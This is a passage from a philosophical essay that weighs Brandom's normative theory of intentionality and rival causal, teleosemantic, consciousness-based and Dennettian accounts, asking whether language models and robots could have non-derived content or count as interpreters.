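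If the ticket-taker would open the door to a ticket-holder from abroad, that seems to count against the local rule. But Brandom insists that people can take the wrong attitude to someone, so a defender of the local rule can reply that the ticket-taker would be making a mistake. Brandom appealed to the possibility of error to refute theories based on dispositions, but here it makes his own theory harder to defend, because any proposed norm is compatible with any behaviour if we count enough of that behaviour as mistaken.

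### Hattiangadi's dilemma

Hattiangadi argues that Brandom has no good way to describe what the ticket-taker is doing. On her reading, he explains normative statuses by people's attributions of them, these attributions by practical attitudes, and the attitudes by dispositions to impose sanctions, which can be as crude as a beating. She imagines two members of a community that doesn't yet have concepts. John points at something and makes the sounds "that's red". Emma hears him, becomes disposed to punish him in some circumstances and not in others, and later punishes him.

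If we describe Emma only by her dispositions, we can't tell what she has punished John for. She may have taken him to be committed to "that's not blue" or to "that's not grue", and her blows are the same in either case. We could settle the question by adding that Emma judges John to have broken a particular commitment, but a judgement has content, and Brandom set out to explain how anything comes to have content. Hattiangadi concludes that the account either fails to determine which norm is in force or presupposes the content it was meant to explain.

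Brandom can partly answer this dilemma, because he never agreed that sanctions are mere dispositions. Marchettoni (2014), in *Brandom's Theory of the Institution of Norms*, distinguishes two of Brandom's arguments. First, rewarding people means doing them good and punishing them means doing them harm, and good and harm are already normative notions. Second, a sanction may consist entirely in a change of status, as when a community responds to a breach by withholding a licence. Salis (2019), in *Implicit Norms*, uses the second argument to defend Brandom. He argues that beating someone with a stick is a sanction only against a background of attitudes in which the blow changes what the offender may do, and that the physical act alone would leave the norm undetermined.

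Marchettoni finds neither argument convincing. He imagines a stream of cars in which drivers show disapproval only by sounding their horns. We could list the manoeuvres that would make each driver sound her horn without using any normative words. Changes of status are harder to describe this way, but he thinks it is possible. In his example, members of a community who neglect a task from one set must do a task from a second set, then a third, and only after that suffer a penalty an outsider would recognise. The other members respond to each failure by changing what they are disposed to do next. Marchettoni calls this a second-order disposition, a disposition to alter one's other dispositions.

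This seems to show that an observer could predict who will sound her horn and when, but it doesn't show which rule of the road the drivers are enforcing. Marchettoni accepts this consequence, and says that once we describe people by their dispositions, there are no shared norms left for them to follow. He also thinks someone could in principle write out such dispositions as instructions and build an agent that behaves rationally. On his reading, then, a machine could do everything Brandom's scorekeepers do. But this would not satisfy Brandom, who holds that scorekeepers can be wrong about what somebody is really committed to.

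### Circularity, selection and mutual expectation

The American philosopher Gideon Rosen pressed the other side of the dilemma in *Who Makes the Rules Around Here?* (1997). Brandom says that attitudes can explain statuses only if we mean the attitudes that it would be proper to adopt. Rosen likened this to saying that a painting is an authentic Vermeer if and only if someone correctly attributes it to Vermeer, which is true but doesn't explain what makes a painting a Vermeer. The comparison shows that Brandom has a problem even if he never tries to build norms out of dispositions. Similarly, it would be true but unhelpful to tell an engineer that her machine attributes commitments if and only if we can properly treat it as attributing them.

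Roden counts Dennett's 2006 essay *The Evolution of "Why?"* among the works that turn the gerrymandering objection against Brandom. Kiesselbach's *Constructing Commitment* (2012) also draws on the essay, for the suggestion that natural selection among customs could explain why people count rather than "quount". Quounting is just like counting except that it allows one to go straight from 28,763,542 to 28,763,544.

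A history of this kind explains why one practice survived instead of a rival. Training could play a similar role for a machine, since it also favours some ways of continuing a series over others. But a finite course of training, like a finite history, is consistent with more than one rule. Selection also doesn't obviously explain why skipping a number would be an error and not merely unusual. This is less of a problem for Dennett than for Brandom, because Dennett never claimed a sharp line between real norms and useful patterns.

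The Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath offered Brandom more help. His paper *Brandom on the sources of normativity*, published in French in 2001, calls the first chapter of *Making It Explicit* one of the book's most unsatisfactory sections. According to Roden, Heath suggests that norms arise when two people form expectations about each other. One acts in a certain way and expects the other to respond with a sanction. The other is disposed to sanction some acts and not others, and the first recognises this. If the two converge over time on a single pattern of behaviour, Heath says, we may treat it as a norm between them.

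The proposal answers the complaint that nothing determines which regularity matters, since the two parties' expectations now determine it. Roden objects that an expectation is already about something. Two pendulum clocks on the same beam can also fall into step, though neither expects anything of the other. If we remove the expectations from Heath's account, it no longer distinguishes the two people from the clocks, but if we keep them, it assumes intentionality. The same problem arises with two programs that adjust to each other until their outputs stabilize.

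### Roden's conclusion about possible minds

One could still defend Brandom by saying that behaviour is governed by a norm if an interpreter would properly read it that way. The interpreter might be an ordinary member of our own speech community, or an ideally rational being who knew all the facts about the behaviour. Roden replies that this defence faces the difficulty that Brandom found in Dennett, because it doesn't say what qualifies anything as an interpreter. He writes that interpretability is "ill defined unless we have some conception of what is doing the interpreting".

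Calling the interpreter "ideal" doesn't help. An ideal interpreter would presumably prefer addition to quus and the ordinary ticket rule to the local one, but that assumes it shares our sense of which rules are natural. A being with other concepts might know all the same facts about the evening at the hall and prefer a different reading. We would need a reason to count that being as less than ideal, or as not an interpreter at all.

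Roden calls the connection between minds and interpretation "unilluminating" because it only points to the techniques that people happen to use for understanding one another. People know little about how these techniques work, so they can't tell by reflection which features any interpreter must share. Roden doesn't conclude that the connection is false.

His main interest is in what this implies for posthumans, by which he means nonhuman agents that could descend from human beings through some technical process, whether biological or not. He argues against a view that he calls anthropologically bounded posthumanism. On this view, every possible agent has to meet certain conditions, human agents can discover these conditions by thinking about their own agency, and so we know in advance that any posthuman agent would meet them too. If Brandom's account supplied the conditions, then all posthumans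 would be members of communities who use language and assess one another's reasons. Roden holds that neither it nor its interpretationist relatives supply them, and that these theories give us "no future-proof constraints" on what kinds of mind or agent there could be. He prefers what he calls anthropologically unbounded posthumanism, which leaves it to experience and technology to show what such agents would be like. (He also thinks that some of them might be impossible for us to interpret at all.)

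Roden's argument is stronger against Brandom's reasons for his conditions than against the conditions themselves. People knew that a fire needs air long before they could explain combustion. Similarly, every interpreter might have to keep score on others and let them keep score on it, even if nobody can explain how scorekeeping arises from simpler behaviour. But people learned that fire needs air by watching many fires, some of which went out. Our only examples of full-blown interpreters are human beings, and reflecting on a single kind of interpreter won't tell us which of its features are essential. Roden is therefore right to doubt that the conditions hold for every possible mind, although he hasn't shown that they don't.

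Brandom does tell us something about what an interpreter is, since he says a good deal about what interpreters do. But he says it in normative terms, which makes the account hard to apply to a particular candidate. For example, a program might moderate an online forum and mute people who keep repeating claims that others have refuted. If every post it has punished also lacked a link to a source, it may be enforcing a norm about evidence or a norm about links. Its designers can run further tests, but whichever norm we favour, we can dismiss a result that conflicts with it as a malfunction.

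However, all of this is equally true of a human moderator. The gerrymandering objection shows that behaviour alone doesn't establish that either a person or a machine is interpreting, so it gives us no reason to think that people can interpret and machines can't. We don't ordinarily raise it against the human moderator because we already treat her as someone who has reasons and can be mistaken about them. It remains unclear what would entitle us to treat the program in the same way, or to refuse to.

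### Kiesselbach's virtuous circle

Kiesselbach defends Brandom by arguing that the circle is harmless. He accepts that practical attitudes are responsive dispositions, that we can describe each of them in non-normative terms, and that such descriptions never add up to a norm. But he thinks the critics overlook that saying something is correct is itself a way of taking part in the practice. A theorist who does so displays her own attitude and influences other people's.

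Kiesselbach explains this with paper money. A dollar note has value because many people are disposed to exchange it for goods. Once enough of them are, an individual can misjudge its value. Someone who thinks a new Rolls-Royce is worth only a thousand dollars is wrong. Suppose an economist in a small market announces that a certain note is worth one loaf of bread, while everyone else thinks it is worth two. If she means it, the others will hurry to buy her notes for a loaf each, and she can't turn them away by saying that her remark was purely descriptive. If the market is small enough, her willingness to trade at that price may help to make it the right one. The valuing and the value depend on each other, but Kiesselbach doesn't think this makes his explanation circular, because the circularity is in the market he is describing.

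He argues that meaning works in the same way. Suppose you order water and the waiter brings tea, because he uses "water" for any liquid that is at least 99 per cent H2O. You tell him that in a restaurant "water" means clear water. If he goes along with this, your saying so has helped to make it true, at least between the two of you. On this account, people use words such as "correct" and "means" to align one another's dispositions, and they need such words most when their dispositions differ.

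Quus then looks less threatening. Kiesselbach points out that clocks and computers also have dispositions that in principle go on forever, and that nobody finds this mysterious. The puzzle was how a particular step could be wrong. He answers that when we call the step wrong, we express an attitude that belongs to the system of attitudes in which it counts as wrong. He admits that this changes the project from explaining how norms arise from facts that involve no norms to describing what people do when they talk about norms, and he concludes that the original question was a bad one. Anyone who wanted that question answered, as Hattiangadi and Roden do, will regard this as a concession.

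Kiesselbach's account does include something like a test for interpreters. He imagines a Martian that knows the position of every particle on Earth over a long period. The Martian could predict when a person will say that a word means such and such. But Kiesselbach denies that it would know, in the full sense, what our words mean, because it most likely couldn't take part in our practices and we wouldn't accept its authority over how we speak. He says we shouldn't describe something as a speaker unless we are prepared to grant it this authority.

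The test gives an uncertain result for a language model. People already ask such systems what words mean and change how they write as a result, but they do the same with dictionaries, and nobody thinks a dictionary is a speaker. Unlike a dictionary, a model can reply when someone disputes a definition, which brings it closer to the customer and the waiter. But whether we are prepared to grant it authority is a fact about us, and we might grant authority to a machine that doesn't deserve it or refuse it to one that does. Kiesselbach can say only that people who disagree about this are making moves in the same practice.

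Trafford (2017), in *Reconstructing Intersubjective Norms*, takes Kiesselbach's idea further. He also accuses Brandom of circularity, but thinks that norms can grow out of the small adjustments people make to one another in conversation, often unintentionally. A speaker may begin a sentence without having decided how it will end and let the listener finish it. For Trafford, norms are the regularities that such feedback produces and reinforces. Machines would qualify as interpreters more easily on this view, since it requires neither a stable community nor fully formed thoughts beforehand. But if norms are regularities, we again have to ask which regularity the feedback has reinforced.

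### Interpreting from the inside

Brandom himself responds by no longer looking for a standpoint outside the practice from which to explain it. In the last chapter of *Making It Explicit*, he writes, "We are always already inside the game of giving and asking for reasons." This fits his view that norms depend on further norms all the way down. Anyone who interprets a community's members as making claims has to keep score on them, just as the members do with one another. Brandom concludes that interpreting a community from outside is not ultimately distinct from belonging to it, so the interpreter and those interpreted belong to a single community.

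This removes the need for an ideal interpreter, because we are the interpreters. We still can't admit anything we like, since we can't make much sense of a lectern or a pair of lanterns as keeping score on us. To interpret something as a scorekeeper, we have to find it attributing commitments, noticing incompatible claims and responding to challenges. Marchettoni notes that Brandom later reduced the requirements to six practices that any potential interlocutor would need, and explicitly allowed for extraterrestrials and digital computers. So the account does specify what we must find in a machine to count it as one of us.

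It is less clear what to do when people disagree about what they have found. Suppose one engineer treats an agent's report as a claim, asks the agent for evidence and holds it to what it said, while her colleague treats the same report as an instrument reading. Brandom would say that one of them may be mistaken, but whoever decides will be another scorekeeper who already includes the machine or leaves it out. Human beings face the same difficulty in theory, but in practice they have long included one another, whereas the dispute over a new kind of candidate is about whether to include it at all.

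### Finding the norm afterwards

Brandom's later work on Hegel, which culminates in *A Spirit of Trust* (2019), suggests that a practice need not settle its norms all at once. He models this on how judges decide cases. A judge who has to decide whether an electric scooter is a vehicle may find that no earlier court considered the question. She selects and arranges past decisions so that they appear to lead towards a rule, and applies it to the scooter. Brandom describes her as reconstructing "a determinately contentful norm that is seen to have been implicit all along". Later judges will assess her decision in the same way, and may decide that she got it wrong.

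*Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020), a post on the blog Divine Curation, offers a possible answer to Roden. Regular behaviour fits countless norms. We can exclude some of them by considering what people would do in other circumstances, and more by considering how they correct one another. This never leaves a single norm, but it may leave few enough that it makes sense to say people are following one. The remaining indeterminacy is useful because it gives later judges room to develop the law. On this reading, the ticket-taker's behaviour doesn't yet determine whether a ticket admits a foreigner, and the question is settled when somebody has to decide it.

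This seems closer to how people follow rules than the demand for a norm that covers every case in advance. Its implications for Hattiangadi's dilemma are less clear, because the judge looks back over decisions that were already about something, whereas Emma and the ticket-taker are supposed to show how anything came to be about something in the first place. Kiesselbach thinks the circle is harmless, but he observes that if Brandom's original account was viciously circular, the historical version must be too.

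Under retrospective reconstruction, a machine's standing may depend partly on what happens later. Its early outputs could come to count as claims if later interpreters can trace a developing norm through them, including the times it corrected itself and others. Those interpreters might instead find that all the corrections came from its users and developers, and that it contributed nothing to the norm. But somebody has to do the reconstructing. If people and machines both tried and disagreed, we would first have to decide whether the machines' versions counted as interpretations.

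## Other accounts of non-derived intentionality and what they ask of a machine

The problem that norms raise for Brandom matters less to philosophers who think that content doesn't depend on interpreters. Some hold that a state of an animal or a machine can be about something because of what causes it, while others appeal to the state's history or to consciousness. If any of them is right, a machine could have non-derived content even if nobody had ever kept score on it, though it might still be unable to interpret anyone else.

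### Causes and mistakes

Smoke indicates fire whether or not anyone notices. The American philosophers Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor hoped to explain the content of thoughts by relations of this kind. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske proposed that a signal carries the information that something is so only if, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, the probability that it is so is 1. The connection also has to be lawful, so a stopped clock that happens to show the right time carries no information about the time.

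An account like this doesn't need to presuppose thinkers to explain thoughts. Brandom (2001), in *Modality, Normativity, and Intentionality*, describes the project as conceptual engineering. Dretske and Fodor are less interested in what people ordinarily mean by "representation" than in how to build a state that deserves the name, using only ideas from the natural sciences. If their account works for an animal, there is no obvious reason it shouldn't work for a machine.

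It is harder to explain how anyone could make a mistake. Suppose a hiker sees an echidna and thinks it is a porcupine. If her thought is about whatever reliably causes thoughts of that type, then it is about porcupines or echidnas, and she was right. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Brandom describes a related difficulty about distance. When a bell makes a dog salivate, the effect passes through the air, the dog's eardrum and its auditory nerve. The dog would also salivate if something other than a bell excited the nerve, so its response is more reliably linked to the state of the nerve than to the bell. If a response represented whatever it was most reliably linked to, the dog would be representing its own nerves.

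Dretske at first tried to separate learning from later use. While a child is learning the word "porcupine", adults correct her until only porcupines prompt her to say it, and her later mistakes depart from what she learned. Fodor replied that she would have called an echidna a porcupine during the lessons too, if one had turned up.

Fodor's own solution relies on an asymmetry. Echidnas make the hiker think "porcupine" only because porcupines do. If she learned to tell the two apart, echidnas would stop producing the thought but porcupines would still produce it. If porcupines stopped producing it, however, echidnas would too. Her thought is therefore about porcupines. Critics asked why one link should depend on the other, if not because she already means porcupine by the word. Fodor answered that the dependence would be enough for content whatever explained it, and that he had described it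 without mentioning meaning.

To apply this to a language model, suppose one of its internal states becomes active whenever a passage is about horses, whether in French or English, and even when the passage describes the animal without naming it. The model's only connection to horses is through text written by people who saw them or heard about them.

Stevan Harnad illustrated his symbol grounding problem in 1990 with someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more unfamiliar symbols. Language models convert words into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, but the same question arises of how these could be about anything outside language. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that an indirect connection to the world can be enough. Most people have never been near enriched uranium,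 but they can think about it because others have passed on what they know.

"Grounding" has several meanings in this literature, including linking words to images and reaching an understanding with a conversation partner. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five and argue that only referential grounding, the connection between a representation and what it represents, bears on the problem. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees but rejects their conclusion that language models have referential grounding.

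The vectors reflect some of the world's structure. In one experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 some colour words alongside the numbers that produce those colours on a screen. The model could then give fairly good numbers for colour words it had not been shown. This doesn't by itself show that the model represents colours, since it is easy to find some way to match one set of things to another. A seating plan might match the structure of a molecule without being about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore also require a causal connection and a further condition that makes error possible.

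Fodor's asymmetry may count against the model. After training, passages about horses would activate the state even if every horse had died. But if the model stopped responding to the passages, horses would have no way to affect it. The link to horses depends on the link to text, but not vice versa, so the state seems to be about text. Humans face a version of this problem, because horses reach them only through patterns of light on the retina. Fodor's response was that no particular pattern matters, since horses can look countless different ways. The model responds to horses under many descriptions and in several languages, so someone could make the same argument for it, but all of these descriptions are text.

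### What a state has the job of doing

A frog will snap at a drifting speck of dirt. The American philosopher Ruth Millikan, who set out her view in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), explains why this is a mistake by looking at the frog's ancestors. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals still have hearts. Pumping is therefore a heart's function, even if a particular heart is too weak to do it. Similarly, the state that makes the frog snap has the function of helping it catch food, because that is how states like it helped earlier frogs survive.

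Hearts have a function but aren't about anything, so having a function isn't enough for having content. As Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Millikan adds that a state with content must perform its function by corresponding to how things are. A honeybee's dance sends other bees to nectar because features of the dance correspond to where the nectar is. If there is no nectar where the dance sends them, the dance has misrepresented the nectar's location.

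The advantage over a purely causal account is clearest in an example that Dretske introduced and Brandom discusses. Certain bacteria in the northern hemisphere contain tiny magnets that draw them towards geomagnetic north. Oxygen is toxic to these bacteria, and in their surroundings north is also down, where the water contains less of it. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria may swim to their deaths even though their sensors are working properly. The magnets correlate with north, with depth and with low oxygen, so correlation doesn't determine which of these they represent. Millikan says they represent low oxygen, because reaching it kept earlier bacteria alive.

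Millikan's critics often raise a case invented by Donald Davidson. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate walks home and greets his friends, but it has no history, so on Millikan's account it has no beliefs. Many people find this absurd. Defenders of the account usually accept that the duplicate has no beliefs, because they think that without a history nothing would make some of its responses correct and others mistaken.

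Coelho Mollo and Millière accept it for machines too. They imagine an untrained model whose parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does, happen to start with exactly the values of a trained one. It would produce the same sentences, but at first none of its states would represent anything. A little further training would begin to give them functions. An ordinary copy of the trained model would presumably be different, because copying would explain why it had those values.

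### Whether training counts as selection

Natural selection works on a population, in which the traits of organisms that leave more offspring become more common. Training a neural network usually involves a single network. Its developers show it a passage, compare the probabilities it gives with the word that comes next, and adjust each parameter slightly to make that word more likely. They repeat this a huge number of times. Nothing has to reproduce, but some internal states last because they contributed to success, while training weakens others.

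In the published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions for a state to represent something. The state must stand in a suitable causal and informational relation to the thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. They count learning and training as selection. This is reasonable if the history is meant to explain why a state is there and what it is supposed to do, since a habit a person learns by trial and error can have a function that is not genetic in origin.

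But the function might only be to predict text. Grindrod asks us to imagine a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression refers to anything. A model trained on enough of it would learn to predict the next words well and could write new passages in the same style. If initial training on English is the same kind of task, success at it doesn't depend on how the world is either. Patrick Butlin had reached a similar conclusion in 2021.

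Coelho Mollo and Millière's main reply concerns the later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers, partly for accuracy. Suppose a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia and raters mark it down. Training then favours states that help it answer "Canberra". These states last because they carry information about Australia, and the model is wrong if the information is wrong.

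They also argue, more tentatively, that prediction alone is sometimes enough. Researchers trained a network on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They found internal states that encoded where the pieces were, and changing these states changed which moves the network predicted. Tracking the board was evidently a good way to predict moves. Grindrod's invented language corresponds to nothing that a network could track, so it is not a counterexample to this claim. It is less clear how much ordinary writing resembles records of a board game.

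Grindrod finds the appeal to ratings implausible. People began to wonder whether language models meant anything because the models were impressive, and they were impressive before anyone rated their answers. It would be odd, he thinks, if "a relatively marginal procedure" made the difference between having content and lacking it. Coelho Mollo and Millière respond that content and impressive performance are separate matters. Simple animals can represent things, and a complicated system might produce fluent text without representing anything. A small amount of training could therefore introduce a standard of truth even if it hardly improved the writing. They add in a later blog post, also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, that this further training has become increasingly important to what models can do.

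A more serious worry is that raters reward what they believe, even if it is false. If most of them thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, the same procedure would favour states that helped the model say so. Cojocariu argues that the model's history gets its connection to the world from these raters. He thinks that theories like Millikan's became credible through their application to creatures that had to find food and escape danger, and lose that credibility when applied to systems that succeed by producing acceptable language. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the blog post, pointed out that engineers also tune a heating system's controller until it guides behaviour successfully, and asked how a language model differs if people judge success in both cases.

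Human control of the process can't be decisive. Shepherds choose which dogs to breed, but the resulting dog still sees sheep, and its mistakes about where they are don't depend on the shepherd's opinion. The relevant difference is whether success depends on the sheep or on what somebody thinks about them. When a model is trained on ratings of text, its success often depends on what the raters think. Training it to write code that passes tests does better, because the code either runs or fails whatever anyone believes, though this ties the model's success only to programs.

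The case is better still for some robots. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and the company Physical Intelligence's models, which developers train on images, language and records of physical action together. Training favours some of the models' internal states because those states help the robot do something, such as put a cup on a shelf. On their view, adding a body without this kind of training makes no difference. A robot called SayCan used a language model to break instructions into steps, but its developers didn't adjust the language model when the robot dropped something. Training on pictures isn't enough either, since a network that learns only to match photographs with captions may not need to represent anything beyond the match.

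None of this shows that a model understands what its states represent, and Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that it does. Cells in a mammal's visual cortex can represent edges without knowing what an edge is. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) objects that this leaves little reason to care whether a model is grounded. But grounding matters a good deal to someone asking whether a machine could have non-derived content, even if the machine turns out not to be an interpreter. The Othello network may represent a black piece in the corner, but it doesn't treat its opponent as believing that the piece is there.

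It may also be hard to say what such states represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model with an unusual history might divide up the world in ways that don't match human concepts. If so, the state that responds to passages about horses could represent something people have no word for.

### Borrowing a language

Grindrod thinks philosophers have mostly asked about the wrong kind of content. They have applied theories of what gives mental states their content to language models, and he agrees that the models probably don't meet the conditions those theories set. But people encounter the models' words. An ant that happened to trace a sentence in the sand would not have used it meaningfully, whereas a person who wrote the same sentence on a postcard would have. Grindrod asks whether a language model is more like the ant or the person.

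He first considers Gareth Evans's account of names. Evans distinguished producers, who can recognise and deal with the bearer of a name, from consumers, who pick up the name and the information that goes with it. Aristotle's students were producers of the name "Aristotle". Everyone alive now is a consumer of it, but can still use it to refer to Aristotle. Grindrod argues that language models are consumers too. They have stored much of what people say about Aristotle and can rephrase it, expand on it and answer questions about it. Unlike people, they are never producers, so they depend entirely on others to maintain the link between names and their bearers.

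Grindrod's other model is Millikan's account of language, which relies on a different kind of history from her account of the frog. Words survive because speakers and hearers both gain from using them in a certain way. A sentence that states something has the function of giving the hearer a true belief, even when it fails to do so or the speaker isn't thinking about what she is saying. If a language model produces a word because of the function it has served among speakers, the new occurrence belongs to the same lineage and has the same function. Grindrod contrasts this with a crude program that chooses each word based only on the previous one, and so captures too little of why people use the words. The difference seems to be a matter of degree, since the crude program's statistics also come from people who were using words for a purpose.

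Many philosophers would object that speakers need certain intentions in order to refer. "Aristotle" may name the philosopher or the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis, and something has to determine which one a remark is about. Kripke required a speaker to intend to refer to the same person as those from whom she learned the name, and Evans required an intention to take part in a particular naming practice. Grindrod proposes that what follows in the conversation might settle the reference without such an intention, as it would if the next sentence mentioned shipping. He admits that words such as "that" are harder, because people often settle what these words refer to by pointing.

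Meaning borrowed from a community need not be derived. Most human speakers borrow the meaning of "Aristotle" or "uranium" in this way, and we don't conclude that their words mean something only to other people. If Grindrod is right, the sentence "She thought the meeting was on Thursday" can be about a colleague's belief when a language model produces it. This leaves open whether the model is attributing the belief to her, because on this view a sentence can be meaningful without anything going on in its producer's mind.

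### Brandom on causes and functions

Brandom criticises Dretske's and Fodor's project on the ground that causes don't directly explain why a belief ought to be true. He doesn't claim that misrepresentation is fatal to it. Somebody who believes that the bridge is open is wrong if it is closed, but a lawful connection means only that one thing varies with another. To find an error in it, we have to favour one of the many things the state correlates with, and the correlations don't determine which.

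He thinks Millikan's approach is more promising, because functions do supply a standard. It also avoids a circularity. A tin opener's function depends on what its designer had in mind, so comparing beliefs to tin openers can't explain what it is to have something in mind. Functions that come from natural selection don't depend on a designer's intentions. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument about ratings is vulnerable to this circularity, since what counts as success in training depends on what people want from the model.

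Brandom also points out that selection itself relies on lawful dependence. He borrows an example of a device that lets small marbles through and keeps large ones back. If all the small marbles happen to be red, only red marbles get through, but the device is still sorting by size, because it would have let through a small blue marble and stopped a large red one. Millikan's claim that the bacteria represent oxygen depends on similar facts about what would have happened to their ancestors. Her theory therefore adds to accounts like Dretske's rather than replacing them, and Brandom doesn't consider its reliance on such facts a defect.

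Brandom disagrees more deeply with the demand that we explain norms in terms of something else. Many philosophers once distrusted talk of what is possible or necessary, and wanted to reduce it to plain description or do without it. Brandom follows Kant and Sellars in replying that plain description already involves such talk. To call a rod rigid is to imply something about what would happen if you tried to bend it. Likewise, anyone who can use the word "rigid" can already tell some correct uses of it from incorrect ones. So, on his view, we can accept norms without first reducing them to causes or functions. He calls Millikan's attempt to explain norms through biology a tour de force, and sees his own social account as an alternative that need not exclude hers.

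This allows Brandom to use words such as "commitment" without defining them in terms of physics or biology. But it doesn't help much with a machine, because we would want to know whether normative words apply to this particular system in its own right, not whether they make sense. With Millikan's theory, we at least know to look at how the system's states came to be there.

### The Chinese room and the appeal to consciousness

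In 1980, Searle asked readers to imagine him locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He doesn't know they are questions, but he looks up the shapes and passes out the ones the rules prescribe. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are corresponding with a native speaker. Searle understands no Chinese, and he argues that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand any either, because it would have nothing he lacks. He concludes that manipulating symbols by their shape isn't enough to know what they mean.

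The argument changes little for a language model, which contains no such rule book. Someone with unlimited patience could do the model's arithmetic by hand and turn the results into Chinese characters without learning Chinese.

Many critics replied that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that he was the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand. This answer is not decisive, because there might then be a process in him that understood Chinese even though he had no access to it. Searle found this idea absurd, but his opponents find it no stranger than the fact that a person understands Chinese although none of her neurons does. Other critics proposed putting the computer in a robot with cameras. Searle replied that the cameras would just send more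 symbols into the room.

Searle thought that a machine could think, since he regarded the brain as a biological machine whose causal powers give rise to consciousness and intrinsic intentionality. He held that a program simulating the brain does not produce either of these, just as a simulated storm does not make anyone wet. He considered it an empirical question whether something other than a brain could have the same causal powers.

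More recently, the phenomenal intentionality programme, which Terence Horgan and John Tienson helped to establish in 2002, has made consciousness central. It holds that the basic kind of content comes from what an experience is like for the person having it. Suppose a computer gave experiences exactly like yours to a brain that had always been in a vat. When you saw an apple, it would seem to the brain, too, that something red and round was in front of it. No apple would ever have affected the brain, and natural selection wouldn't have shaped it. If its experience nevertheless presented a red, round thing, then content of this kind wouldn't depend on causes or history.

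Defenders also think that consciousness can explain why a thought is about one thing and not another. For example, it seems to you that you are adding, not following Kripke's strange rule quus. Kripke argued that no feeling could settle this, because even if adding had a special feeling, we would still have to ask what that feeling required in a new case.

An obvious difficulty is that people have beliefs that aren't conscious. You don't stop believing that Paris is in France when you fall asleep. Searle answered that an unconscious state has content only because it is the sort of state that could become conscious. Uriah Kriegel, in *The Sources of Intentionality* (2011), proposed instead that such states get their content from how an ideal interpreter would take them. On his view, the interpreter's own content comes from consciousness, which offers another way to stop the regress of interpreters.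 A machine without consciousness could then have beliefs in virtue of being interpreted as having them, but it could not be the kind of interpreter that gives unconscious states their content.

There is no agreed method for finding out whether a language model is conscious. A model may output the claim that it is, but it learned to produce such language from people describing their own experience. Cojocariu, who treats grounding as something organisms achieve in experience, concludes that no test conducted in language could distinguish genuine grounding from a sufficiently powerful mastery of words. That seems right if grounding is what he says it is. It also means that we can't use his account to judge whether present machines have grounding without a separate theory of consciousness.

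### Whether sapience needs sentience

Brandom has remarked that the prospects of artificial intelligence depend on whether sapience presupposes sentience. If assessing reasons requires the ability to feel, then a machine that keeps score flawlessly is still not an interpreter unless it is also sentient.

Ryan Simonelli, in *Sapience without Sentience*, argues that a system could be sapient without being sentient. He starts from inferentialism, the view that having a concept consists in mastering a word's role in reasoning. If that is right, a system could in principle acquire concepts by training on text, and so understand what it was talking about. He grants that every sapient creature we know of is also sentient, but he sees no reason why a future sapient language model would have to be sentient too.

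Brandom's own account seems to require somewhat more than Simonelli's. Brandom denies that links between words are enough to give "red" its meaning, so a system trained only on text would still need the ability to respond to red things. A camera can do that without feeling anything. Punishment for breaking the rules is a harder case. If punishing people has to mean hurting them, only a creature that can suffer can belong to the practice from the beginning. But Brandom also allowed sanctions that only change someone's standing, such as losing the right to make a claim, and these don't have to hurt.

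Searle would say that all of this leaves out understanding. On his view, a system could respond to red things, draw the right conclusions and withdraw claims it couldn't defend, and still only be manipulating symbols, as he imagined doing in the Chinese room. Simonelli and Searle could agree about everything such a system does and still disagree about whether it understands. Their disagreement is about whether understanding a claim is just being able to do certain things with it or also requires conscious experience. More impressive machines won't resolve that, but a good argument that some part of reasoning depends on feeling might.

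### Dennett's denial of original content

In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), Dennett argued that these philosophers are all looking for something that doesn't exist. He began with a drinks machine that goes into a certain state, Q, whenever it detects an American quarter. A metal slug of the right kind can also put it into Q, by mistake. Its owner then sends it to Panama, where quarter-balboas happen to have the same effect on it. Once people there are using it for quarter-balboas, Q indicates a quarter-balboa and an American quarter is the wrong coin, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

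Most people accept this about a drinks machine, and accept that on the day it arrived there may have been no fact about which coin Q indicated. Dennett thinks the same is true of people. Suppose somebody takes you, while you are asleep, to a planet where the animals that look like horses are a different species. When you wake up and think "There's a horse", you are presumably wrong. If you stay there for life, you will eventually be thinking about the local animals. Believers in original intentionality feel that there must be a fact about when your thoughts came to be about those animals. Dennett denies that there is any fact about this beyond what your history and your use of the thought make it reasonable to say.

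His other main example is a robot. You want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you arrange to spend the next few hundred years frozen in a capsule. The capsule needs energy and protection, and conditions in any one place might change, so you build a robot to carry you around. You can't foresee everything it will meet, and other people's robots will be competing with it, so it has to be able to look for energy, notice danger, revise its plans and judge whether other robots are likely to cooperate. It may come to pursue aims that you never had.

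According to Searle, a robot built to preserve you has no intentionality of its own, because what its states are about depends on your purposes. Dennett argues that if the robot's aims and beliefs are derived for this reason, then yours are too, since natural selection built you to preserve your genes. He draws here on the biologist Richard Dawkins, who described living things as survival machines for their genes. You may care about things that do nothing for your genes, but the robot may likewise care about things that do nothing for you. Dennett concludes that the robot could have whatever intentionality people have.

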